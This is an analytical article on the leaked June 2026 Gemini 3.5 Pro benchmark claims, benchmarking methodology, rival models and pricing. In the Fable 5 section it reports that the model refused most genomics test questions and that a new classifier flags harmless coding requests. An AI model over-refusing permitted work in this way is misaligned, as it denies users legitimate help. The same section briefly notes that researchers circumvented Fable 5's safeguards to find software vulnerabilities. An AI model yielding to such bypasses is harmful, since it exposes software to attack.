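# The leaked Gemini 3.5 Pro benchmarks of June 2026 and the comparison with rival models

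## Gemini 3.5 Pro and how AI models are compared

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 as the next flagship of Gemini, the family of general-purpose AI models behind its chatbot, AI search features and coding tools. On 11 June 2026, before Google had released the model, the technology site Geeky Gadgets reported a leak, citing a source called Universe of AI. According to the report, Gemini 3.5 Pro trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in advanced reasoning, coding and tasks that take a model many steps or hours.

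Anthropic and OpenAI are Google's main competitors in building frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. People usually judge which company is ahead by test scores, but the Geeky Gadgets article contains none. To judge its claim, a reader needs to know what Google was selling at the time, what it had promised, and how models are scored.

### Pro and Flash

Google sells each generation of Gemini in more than one size. Pro models are larger, more capable and meant for harder problems, while Flash models are smaller, answer faster and cost less. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, contrasts the Flash models with Google's "flagship frontier model", a position held by Pro. The number in the name marks the generation, so a new Flash can have a higher number than the best Pro available. In June 2026, for example, customers could use Gemini 3.5 Flash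 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a public preview on 19 February 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.1 Pro preview*. Developers and subscribers could use the model while Google continued to improve it. In its release post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, Google promised general availability "soon".

The model initially ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one of the main public rankings, with 57 points. The index is a weighted average of several benchmarks that the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs. The model led on six of the ten tests then included, though *Gemini Takes the Lead* also noted weaker results in some tests of agentic work, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps. Less than four months later, Geeky Gadgets placed Google behind its rivals.

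The Pro and Flash lines had moved close together in price. For prompts under 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50 and $9, three quarters of the Pro price.

### What Google promised on 19 May

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 generation at I/O, its annual developer conference, and released Flash the same day. The company wrote in *Gemini 3.5* that its own staff were already using Pro and that it looked forward to "rolling it out next month". The chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026*, the edited text of his keynote, that the model was "showing great improvements". At a press briefing before the event, he had said that Google was "still testing and refining it", according to eWeek's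 *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It's Still Not Here* (2026), which also reported that Pro had not yet been released.

Pichai also said that 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on almost all benchmarks. But Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published that month, still describes 3.1 Pro as "the most generally capable model". The paper's results partly explain the discrepancy, because the older Pro kept its lead on both reasoning tests and on one test of long documents. They also show why Google's customers were waiting for a new Pro, since the newest Gemini was a small model and the large one was a generation behind.

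Many people had expected Gemini 3.5 Pro at the conference, and the audience groaned when Pichai asked for another month. He gave no reason for the delay, and Google did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to Business Insider's *I/O 2026* (2026). In Business Insider's *Google Delayed the Gemini 3.5 Pro AI Model* (2026), a reporter who sat in the audience said he thought Google was holding the model back to make it better at coding, where Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had won over many developers.

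He argued that Google could use data from Antigravity, its coding service, to improve the larger Pro model before release. Google had just made 3.5 Flash the main model in Antigravity, and every developer who used the service would leave evidence of what worked. If someone starts a project and abruptly stops, for instance, the model's output was probably wrong. Google could use such signals in reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Coding suits this method well because working code is easy to tell from broken code.

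The reporter called this a theory, and it is a plausible guess. It fits a remark by Pichai, who said that heavy use of Google's internal developer tools had created a feedback loop that helped the company improve 3.5. Those tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by May. But Pichai was describing a benefit of Flash, and he did not connect it with the date for Pro. Google could also have collected the same data just as easily after a release.

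More importantly for the June leak, the model was still changing. During development a company saves many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the one it releases may differ from all the ones outsiders saw. Rumours about Gemini in the spring of 2026 were often about checkpoints. In mid-May, for example, the blog post *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak* (2026) passed on a Chinese media report of a Gemini checkpoint possibly codenamed Cappuccino, and warned readers against treating the news as an official launch. A poor result from one checkpoint in early June would be weaker evidence about the finished product than about that checkpoint, especially if Google was using the extra weeks to fix that weakness.

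### How a score comes about

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA-Diamond, among the simplest, has 198 science questions, each with four possible answers. A program sends each question to the model with an instruction on how to reply, picks out the letter the model chose and checks it against the answer key. Even with a test this simple, testers have choices to make. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compares four public programs that run this test and finds that each uses a different instruction. The programs also differ in their default "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.

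On a simple test, these choices matter little. Epoch AI tried several instructions and temperatures on one open model and got averages up to six points apart, a spread that chance could explain. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about three percentage points for a model that gets three quarters of 198 questions right. A lead of two or three points on a test of this size may therefore be due to chance.

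Coding tests are much more sensitive to the set-up. In a typical test, the model has to fix a fault in an existing program or complete a job in a computer terminal, which takes many steps. It relies on software called a harness (Epoch AI says "scaffold"), which gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software problems, switching only the harness changed results by up to 11 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. Epoch AI considers the harness the largest single influence on results in tests of this kind.

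The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), for example, has two rows for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work in a computer terminal. In the first row, every model used the same harness, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. The second row gives the best score that developers had reported with a harness of their choice. GPT-5.3-Codex, running in OpenAI's own Codex, scored nearly 13 points higher than in the first row, which put it well above Gemini's first-row score. Google listed no second score for Gemini. Which model was better at terminal work therefore depended on whether one compared the bare models or the best available products.

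A model's score also depends on the machine that runs the test. If the test environment has a strict memory limit, a momentary spike in memory use can kill a run that would otherwise have succeeded. Engineers at Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings to measure the effect on scores.

Scores also depend on reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher settings usually score better and cost more. Google offered low, medium and high settings for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its February table compares Gemini at "high" with Anthropic's models at "max" and OpenAI's at "xhigh", but each company defines its own labels, and spending can differ greatly between them. Running the whole Artificial Analysis index cost $892 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $2,486 with Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum setting. Google's Deep Think mode, which reasons for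 much longer, solved more of the visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test than ordinary 3.1 Pro, but the gain was under ten points and the price rose from $0.96 to $13.62 a puzzle.

Models answer with some randomness, so testers often run a task several times. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. For k attempts, pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ)/k, where pᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Pass@1 is stricter than letting a model try five times and keeping the best answer. Repeating a task evens out the luck of individual attempts, but it does not make up for a benchmark having too few questions.

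On multiple-choice tests, the tester only has to match a letter. For code, the tester usually runs automatic checks on what the model wrote. Essays, slides and business reports have no answer key, so testers often use a second AI model to grade them, and the choice of grader can affect the result. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis divides the grading of one office-work test among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce any bias toward a grader's own model family. For some tests, the graders compare two submissions at a time, and Artificial Analysis converts the wins into an Elo rating, as in chess.

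Benchmarks can also change while keeping the same name. Between Google's model tables of February and May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on MCP Atlas, a test of how well models work with many software tools, rose by nine points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose by about eight. Two companies are unlikely to have improved existing models by nearly the same amount, so the test or its scoring had probably changed. The Artificial Analysis index changes more openly, with version numbers. The February score of 57 comes from version 4, which *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes as an average of ten benchmarks. Version 5.0.1 has nine, and its scores can't be compared with those from version 4.

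### Who reports the scores

Developers are the first to publish most of their models' scores, usually in a model card. This document describes the model's inputs and outputs, known limits and safety tests, and includes a table of results. The table normally includes rival models, and its figures can come from several sources.

The notes to the May table, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026), show that its figures come from different sources, so some rows compare the models less reliably than others. Google generally ran its own models, with one attempt per task, and copied rivals' figures from their own publications, choosing the highest reasoning effort it could find. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, it ran Gemini with an internal version of its Antigravity harness, so Gemini and its competitors may have been tested under different conditions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 it used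 one standard harness for all models. Google ran all the models itself on a test of long documents, while the ARC-AGI-2 results came from the organisation behind that test.

Epoch AI compared companies' own GPQA scores with its independent runs for frontier models released between 2023 and 2025. Most of the scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. But GPQA gives companies little room to raise a score through the way they run the test. In coding, a company can report an honest score and still gain several points from a harness built around its own model.

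Independent testers try to remove that advantage. Artificial Analysis puts all models through the same prompts and settings. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from official leaderboards and original sources. But a standard harness may understate what a model can do if it performs best inside its maker's product. Epoch AI recommends standard harnesses for comparing models and the leading commercial tools for finding the most a model can do. New models are the hardest to test, because the services that provide access to them often have faults in the first weeks. Independent testers also need access to a model, and in June 2026 the public had no access to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

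A leak can fill that gap if it includes enough detail. In November 2025 the model card for Gemini 3 Pro leaked before the launch. BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* reports that an X user posted a screenshot of the results, a link to the Google page that hosted the document and an archived copy. Readers could therefore check the figures in the document itself. The table named its benchmarks and compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

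## What the leak of 11 June said and where it came from

In his Geeky Gadgets article on the June 2026 leak, Julian Horsey credited the YouTube channel Universe of AI but did not explain how the channel had learned about the model. He wrote of an "unexpected leak" but named no benchmarks and gave no checkpoint, harness or reasoning setting. He also mentioned "initial testing" without saying who had tested the model or on what tasks. By contrast, when Google published scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, it specified in its notes the Terminal-Bench harness (Terminus 2) and the number of SWE-Bench Pro runs averaged for Gemini (five).

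The video may have contained figures that Horsey left out, though that seems unlikely. He did print figures in *Google Cuts Gemini 3.6 Flash Tokens for Coding Tasks* (2026), which also relied on the channel, reporting that token use in coding tasks had dropped from 276 to 97. A table of scores for Google's next flagship would also have attracted attention, but LoreAI's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate ships real-time speech-to-speech in 70+ languages* (2026), a digest of AI news from 11 June, had several items about another new Google model and none about a leak of Gemini 3.5 Pro.

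Three weeks later, in early July, there were still no benchmark scores. A blogger at mejba.me (2026) looked for official information and found no model card, published evaluations or confirmed price. People were instead sharing drawings, screenshots of a game and betting odds on the release date. When another leak about the model circulated that month, AInauten News' *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Leaks with 2 Million Context Window* said that hard benchmarks were still missing. If a benchmark table had leaked in June, people writing about the model in July would probably have known about it.

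### The claims about the model

Of the three weaknesses, Horsey gave details only for coding. For reasoning and long tasks, he said only that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 do better. He gave no example of a problem that Gemini 3.5 Pro had failed, and "reasoning" could mean visual puzzles, science questions or mathematical proofs. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.6, so only someone with early access to both it and Gemini 3.5 Pro could have compared them, and Horsey mentioned no such person.

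Horsey's article is more favourable about images. It reports that the model had improved at visual generation, at understanding text and pictures together, and at drawing in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code as a list of shapes, positions and colours. A model that draws a bicycle in SVG is writing a small program, and it needs some sense of where the wheels go. Horsey treated this as a vision skill, separate from coding, where he said the model was behind. A model can be good at SVG and poor at repairing a large program, but in that case Horsey should have said which kind of coding he meant.

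The SVG claim is plausible because people had been praising Gemini's drawings for months. In February, TestingCatalog's *A new Gemini 3 Pro checkpoint spotted in A/B testing* (2026) described developers' tests of an earlier checkpoint, which did very well at user interfaces and SVG. Similar praise for a later checkpoint appeared in the May rumours. But anyone who followed Gemini rumours could therefore have made the claim without seeing Gemini 3.5 Pro.

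Horsey also reported stricter safeguards against misuse, which might make the model less flexible than "more open-ended AI systems". He did not name those systems. Sending the same borderline requests to several models and counting the refusals would test the claim. Fable 5 would have been an interesting comparison, since LoreAI's digest shows that developers were complaining that week about restrictions in Anthropic's model.

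Finally, Horsey expected Gemini 3.5 Pro to cost more than its competitors. Google had charged $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for its Pro models since Gemini 3 Pro. Theoretically Media, a newsletter, later gave OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.6 Sol, the version it compared with Fable 5, as $5 and $30. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Google would have had to multiply its Pro prices by 2.5 to match Sol. To match Fable 5, it would have had to charge five times as much for input and more than four times as much for output.

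A price rise was quite possible, because Google had raised its prices with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In July it lowered the output price from $9 to $7.50 with the next Flash model, according to 凤凰网's *Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌先交了两张草稿纸* (2026). But Horsey's claim was about competitors, and a Pro that cost more than the last Pro could still be much cheaper than Fable 5.

Geeky Gadgets soon reported nearly the opposite. *谷歌要放大招?*, an article by 卜 published on 6 July by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cited Geeky Gadgets for the claim that Google wanted to sell Gemini 3.5 Pro as the better value, to attract businesses that watch their costs. It seems more likely that neither report was based on a price list than that Google changed its plans in those weeks.

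Horsey's later articles also give reason for caution. He often turns YouTube videos into news stories. In July, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delays Explained* (Horsey, 2026) drew on a different channel, AI Master. On 11 August, *Google Launches Gemini 3.7 Flash to Rival Meta AI Models* (Horsey, 2026), again based on Universe of AI, presented Gemini 3.7 Flash as Google's latest release, although the page's description has only "likely new focus" and its web address includes the word "expected". The article added that the model built on "the earlier Gemini 3.5 Pro", but four days before, FutureSearch's *Gemini 3.5 Pro Release Date* (2026) had noted that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still not out. Since Horsey blurred the line between expected and released models, he may also present rumours as test results.

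### A possible mix-up with DiffusionGemma

Horsey's only technical complaint in the June article was that limitations in "bidirectional processing and code infilling" made Gemini 3.5 Pro less useful to developers. These are odd limitations to single out, and they may belong to a different model.

Most language models write one token at a time, from left to right. For a text of n tokens, the model works its way through the product

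p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a token given the ones before it. This order is awkward for code infilling, in which a programmer has the beginning and end of a piece of code and wants the middle. Suppose the last line returns a variable called "total". The missing lines have to create that variable, but a model that simply continues from the beginning has not seen the last line yet. Developers can get round the problem by putting both ends into the prompt, so that the model reads the ending before it writes the middle.

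On 10 June, the day before Horsey's article, Google released DiffusionGemma, a small experimental model. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) explain in Google's launch post, *DiffusionGemma*, that the model starts with a block of 256 random placeholder tokens and goes over the whole block several times. On each pass it locks in some tokens and uses them as clues to the rest. Each token can depend on every other token in the block, including later ones, which is what "bidirectional" means here. The model still produces the blocks in order, finishing one and adding it to the text so far before it begins the next, according to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*.

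DiffusionGemma works on 256 tokens at once, which makes it up to four times faster on a dedicated graphics processor. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag also claim "significant advantages" for editing in the middle of a text and code infilling. They say its output is worse overall than that of the ordinary Gemma 4, and recommend Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

The two terms in Horsey's complaint appear together in Google's launch post as strengths of DiffusionGemma, and Google DeepMind makes the same connection on its product page. Horsey's article also has a section on DiffusionGemma, which mentions its blocks of 256 tokens, fourfold speed and lower quality, and lists code infilling among its features. A few paragraphs earlier, Horsey says that Gemini 3.5 Pro lacks this ability.

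The most likely explanation is a mix-up between DiffusionGemma and Gemini 3.5 Pro, though this is an inference. The video probably covered both models, since Horsey credited no other source. A presenter might have said that DiffusionGemma can process text in both directions and fill gaps in code, which is harder for ordinary models. Someone summarizing the video in a hurry could have mistaken this for a criticism of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Alternatively, a tester may really have found Gemini 3.5 Pro bad at infilling. But a lack of bidirectional processing would hardly explain why it trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, since both probably write from left to right too.

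If the complaint is a mix-up, the article has no specific evidence about coding. The general claim that Gemini 3.5 Pro was behind in coding could still be true, but the only support for it would be Universe of AI's assertion.

### How the story spread

AInauten News' *Leaked Gemini 3.5 Pro Details Reveal Why Google is Falling Behind* (2026) reproduced the opening of Horsey's article the same day, and the aggregator put the same lines on at least five more pages. Each copy breaks off mid-sentence and ends with a note that the post "appeared first on Geeky Gadgets", the kind of line blogs add automatically to their news feeds. The first page also lists its number of sources as one.

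A short comment differs from page to page. One AInauten News page began its comment with "If the leak is right" and concluded that Google had an "execution problem". Another gave the same verdict in a sentence without that condition. The second page's web address includes the German words for a "growing" gap, although Horsey had measured no gap, let alone at two different times.

Someone who searched for the leak in mid-June could therefore have found seven pages in apparent agreement. They amount to one report. In Bayesian terms, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by

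P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false).

Suppose Horsey was twice as likely to write his article if Gemini 3.5 Pro was behind than if it wasn't. Then the article doubles the odds that it was behind. An aggregator that copies a feed will copy the article whether the claim is true or false, so the six copies don't change the odds any further. A copy would add evidence only if the copier had checked the claim and would have dropped it if it had failed.

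Retelling also made the claim sound better founded than it was. In the Wallstreetcn article of 6 July, 卜 referred to an earlier leak of benchmark data in which Gemini 3.5 Pro was weak in reasoning, coding and long tasks and ranked below both rivals overall. 卜 did not say where the data came from. The source was probably the Geeky Gadgets article or something derived from it, because Horsey listed the same three weaknesses in the same order and named the same rivals. If so, an article that gave no scores was later described as benchmark data with an overall ranking.

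Separate reporting supports one of the three weaknesses Horsey named. According to Southern (2026), in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*, Bloomberg reported in mid-July that coding was one reason for the model's delay. This does not show that Universe of AI had seen test results in June, because people were already saying in May that Google needed to catch up in coding, for instance in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak*.

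### Two other Gemini leaks

The model card leaked in November 2025 came with much more evidence. The file was on Google's cloud storage service. Any customer can store files there, so the domain alone proved little, but the next part of the address began with "deepmind". Google soon took the file down, but people had already saved it. A Bluesky thread, timkellogg.me's *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, included a transcription of the table and, about an hour after the first post, a link to an archived copy.

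The table covers 20 benchmarks and includes some of the test settings. For example, it lists Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, as taken without tools, and SWE-Bench Verified as allowing a single attempt at each task. It also includes results that are unflattering to Google. On SWE-Bench Verified, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%, just behind GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%.

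BGR cautioned that the scores were not official until Google launched the model and published the final card, which might have different numbers. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, the day the leak appeared on X, with a chart of three benchmarks. The Gemini 3 Pro scores in the leak and in the chart agree:

| Benchmark | Leaked table | Google's launch chart |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 37.5% |
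| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 31.1% |

The nine scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on these tests also match. Those matches are weaker evidence, because a forger could have looked up the scores of models that were already out. But nobody outside Google could easily have guessed three results for an unreleased model to a tenth of a point. There is little doubt that the document was genuine, although the chart checks only three of the 20 benchmarks and the transcription has small errors, such as "GPOA" for GPQA.

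The Cappuccino posts of May 2026 offered much less. They began when someone called Lentils wrote that a Gemini 3.5 Pro checkpoint codenamed Cappuccino had started to appear. 36Kr and Xinzhiyuan, the Chinese outlets behind the report in *Gemini 3.5 Pro Leak*, picked the story up on 15 May. The evidence was screenshots, anonymous tests and opinions. People showed SVG drawings, interactive web pages and 3D animations that they attributed to the new model. Some sources put it roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The blog's verdict was "strong signal, weak confirmation".

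Even the model's name was uncertain. Hours before Lentils's post, people were discussing a Gemini 3.2. AI Fire's podcast episode *Gemini 3.2 Pro Leak Just Burned The Current AI Rankings* (2026), recorded five days before Google's I/O conference, promised "leaked performance data" for a model of that name. Google then announced Gemini 3.5 on 19 May, so Lentils had the right number.

Readers could verify far more of the model card than of the other two sources. They could open the document, see where it had come from and compare it with Google's figures within hours. The Cappuccino posts come second. Readers could look at the drawings, give the same request to another model and compare the results, and the version number was a prediction they could soon check at the conference. But a screenshot does not prove which model made the picture, and people tend to post the best of many results. The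 Geeky Gadgets article comes last because it has neither scores to compare nor output to look at.

This ranking reflects only the strength of the evidence, and a poorly supported claim can still be correct. The May posts praised the new model's coding and the June article criticised it, but both might have been right, because they may have described different checkpoints. Geeky Gadgets itself reported in July that Google had retrained the model from scratch. If so, Google may have later abandoned either checkpoint. The rival models used for comparison had also changed. In May people compared Gemini with GPT-5.5, but by 11 June Horsey was comparing it with Fable 5, released that week, and GPT-5.6, which was still unreleased.

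## Which rival models Gemini 3.5 Pro was compared with

When Horsey's article appeared on 11 June, Fable 5 had been publicly available for two days and GPT-5.6 was still unavailable to the public. Google had chosen different rivals three weeks earlier, listing Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in the notes to its May scores for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

In the first week of June, the best available models to compare with Gemini were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT and Codex on 23 April, according to its post, which TestingCatalog reproduced. Developers could build it into their own programs from the next day, according to Blockport's *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5; API Token Prices Double*. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May, according to Tarre (2026), *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.8 with broad gains*. Anthropic said in its launch post that it expected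 to offer all customers a more powerful class of model, called Mythos, within weeks, and it did so 12 days later.

### Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that Anthropic had at first considered the model too dangerous to release. Since April the company had let only a small group of organisations use an earlier Mythos model, mainly to find and fix weaknesses in important software.

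Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 on the same day. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with different safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and at first only the selected organisations could use it.

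Mythos 5 and Fable 5 perform almost equally well on ordinary programming. In the results that OpenAI published in July, Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80%. They differ more in science, where OpenAI left Fable 5 out of a genomics test because it refused most of the questions. Horsey said that Fable 5 was better than Gemini 3.5 Pro at advanced reasoning, but if the problems were about biology, Opus 4.8 may have produced the answers.

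Anyone willing to pay could test Fable 5 until 12 June. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that day, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers but keep its other models available. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

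The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, reported both the suspension and its end.

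Outsiders had about three days to test Fable 5, then went nearly three weeks without it. Someone who read Horsey's article that weekend could not have tested the model on coding. Before Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic added a classifier to block the Amazon researchers' method. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a coding test from July may understate what Fable 5 could do in June.

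### GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, 15 days after Horsey's article. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) came with a system card, the company's equivalent of a model card. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave access only to a small group of partners. According to ndurner's *GPT 5.6 release*, they included Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. The general release, with an updated system card, followed on 9 July.

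GPT-5.6 is a family of three models. The number marks the generation, as in Google's names, and a second name marks the size. Sol is the flagship. Terra is for everyday work, and OpenAI describes it as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. Luna is the fastest and cheapest.

Horsey wrote only "GPT-5.6", which could refer to models of very different ability. On version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, Sol scored almost eight points more than Luna and about four more than GPT-5.5. It would be far worse for Google if its best model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was behind Luna, OpenAI's cheapest new model, than if it was behind Sol, OpenAI's best. Sol also has an "ultra" setting, in which four copies work on a task in parallel by default. Comparing that setting with a single copy of Gemini would partly test how much computing each company was willing to use.

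Some people outside OpenAI may well have had access to GPT-5.6 by 11 June. OpenAI said it had spent several weeks looking for weaknesses before the preview and had brought in outside experts to attack the model's safeguards. Those experts did not necessarily measure how well the model codes, because their job was to make it misbehave.

A direct ranking of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Pro would need results for both models on the same tasks, with the versions and settings named. It would also need enough tasks. If two models attempt n tasks each and solve shares p₁ and p₂ of them, the standard error of the difference is roughly

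√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

If GPT-5.6 solved 60 of 100 coding tasks and Gemini 3.5 Pro solved 55, the gap would be five percentage points with a standard error of about seven, so the result would be weak evidence of which model was better. The standard error would be smaller if both models tended to fail on the same tasks, but readers could calculate this only if the tester published each model's result on every task.

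A tester with early access to Gemini 3.5 Pro could more easily have reached the claim indirectly, by finding the model worse than GPT-5.5, which was public, and assuming that GPT-5.6 would be at least as good as GPT-5.5. That assumption would have been reasonable, and Sol did later beat GPT-5.5 on nearly all the tests in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the post for the general release. But Horsey did not say that his claim rested on a comparison with GPT-5.5. If it did, he should have reported that comparison, which readers could have checked once they got access to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

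### The unnamed Chinese models

Horsey also wrote that open-source models, particularly from China, were doing very well at language and at understanding text and pictures together, often at a lower cost, but he named none of them. Most such models are usually called "open-weight", meaning that the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run it. These are the easiest rivals to test, since no company or government can switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded.

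GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an obvious candidate for comparison, but it arrived too late for Horsey's article. Z.ai gave it to subscribers of its coding plan on 13 June and published the weights three days later (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026). On 16 June, Artificial Analysis reported that the model had scored 51 on its index, 11 points more than its predecessor, and had become the leading open-weight model (*GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). GLM-5.2 also cannot take pictures as input, so it would have been a poor example of understanding text and pictures together.

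The strongest open-weight models on 11 June were probably MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both at 44 points, and Kimi K2.6, at 43. All three come from Chinese companies, and all three scored below the models Google already sold, Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.5 on the same version of the index) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (50.2). Within a week, GLM-5.2 moved slightly ahead of both Google models. Horsey did not say outright that the Chinese models were better than Gemini 3.5 Pro, and their overall scores in early June give little reason to think so. His point about cost is stronger. Z.ai charged $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, less than Google charged for Flash.

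### How the choice of rival changes the answer

The best model to compare Gemini with changed several times in a month:

| Model | When people could use it | Public on 11 June? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | From 23 April | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | From 28 May | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 to 12 June, then from 1 July | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | Subscribers from 13 June, open weights from 16 June | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Selected partners from 26 June, everyone from 9 July | No |

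Opus 4.8 held first place in a leading intelligence ranking for about a week before Fable 5 overtook it, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. On the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5 scored 59.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 58.9, Opus 4.8 55.7 and GPT-5.5 54.8.

Suppose, for illustration, that Google had a finished Gemini 3.5 Pro in early June and that it would have scored 58. Its rank would have changed with the date even though the model stayed the same. On 8 June it would have been ahead of every model the public could use, and on 9 June it would have dropped behind Fable 5. It would have returned to first place after the suspension on 12 June, then fallen to second on 1 July and third on 9 July.

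Most of the change in this example comes from Fable 5, which costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 and belongs to a more expensive class than the earlier rivals. Fable 5 is the right comparison for judging which company has built the most capable model, regardless of price. But a business deciding whether to switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro would probably have looked at Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or something cheaper. Gemini 3.5 Pro could have been behind Fable 5 and still been the best model in that business's price range.

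Horsey's choice of rivals suits the first question better, since he was writing about Google's position in the industry. Including unreleased models also makes sense for that purpose, because a company's best work may not be on sale yet. But a comparison of two unreleased models needs better evidence than a comparison of public ones, because readers can't test the models to correct a mistaken ranking and have to trust whoever made it.

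### Would Gemini 3.5 Pro have cost more?

Horsey gave no figure for the higher price he expected. The rumoured price was $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens.

To see what such prices mean in practice, take a job in which a model reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, for example while it looks through a program and repairs a fault. The cost in dollars is

(200,000 × input price + 20,000 × output price) / 1,000,000.

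The table uses Google's price for prompts under 200,000 tokens, on the assumption that the text is split across several prompts. It excludes discounts for text that a model has already processed.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, rumoured | $15.00 | $60.00 | $4.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $3.00 |
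| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 | $0.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.32 |

At the rumoured price, the job would have cost 40% more with Gemini 3.5 Pro than with Fable 5 and over two and a half times as much as with Sol, so Horsey would have been right about both named rivals. At the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro, it would have cost less than half as much as with Sol, and he would have been wrong about both. At some prices in between, it would have cost more than with Sol but less than with Fable 5, so his claim about "its competitors" would have been right about Sol but not Fable 5.

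At the rumoured price, the same job would have cost about six and a half times as much as with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI only doubled its token prices between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, according to Blockport.

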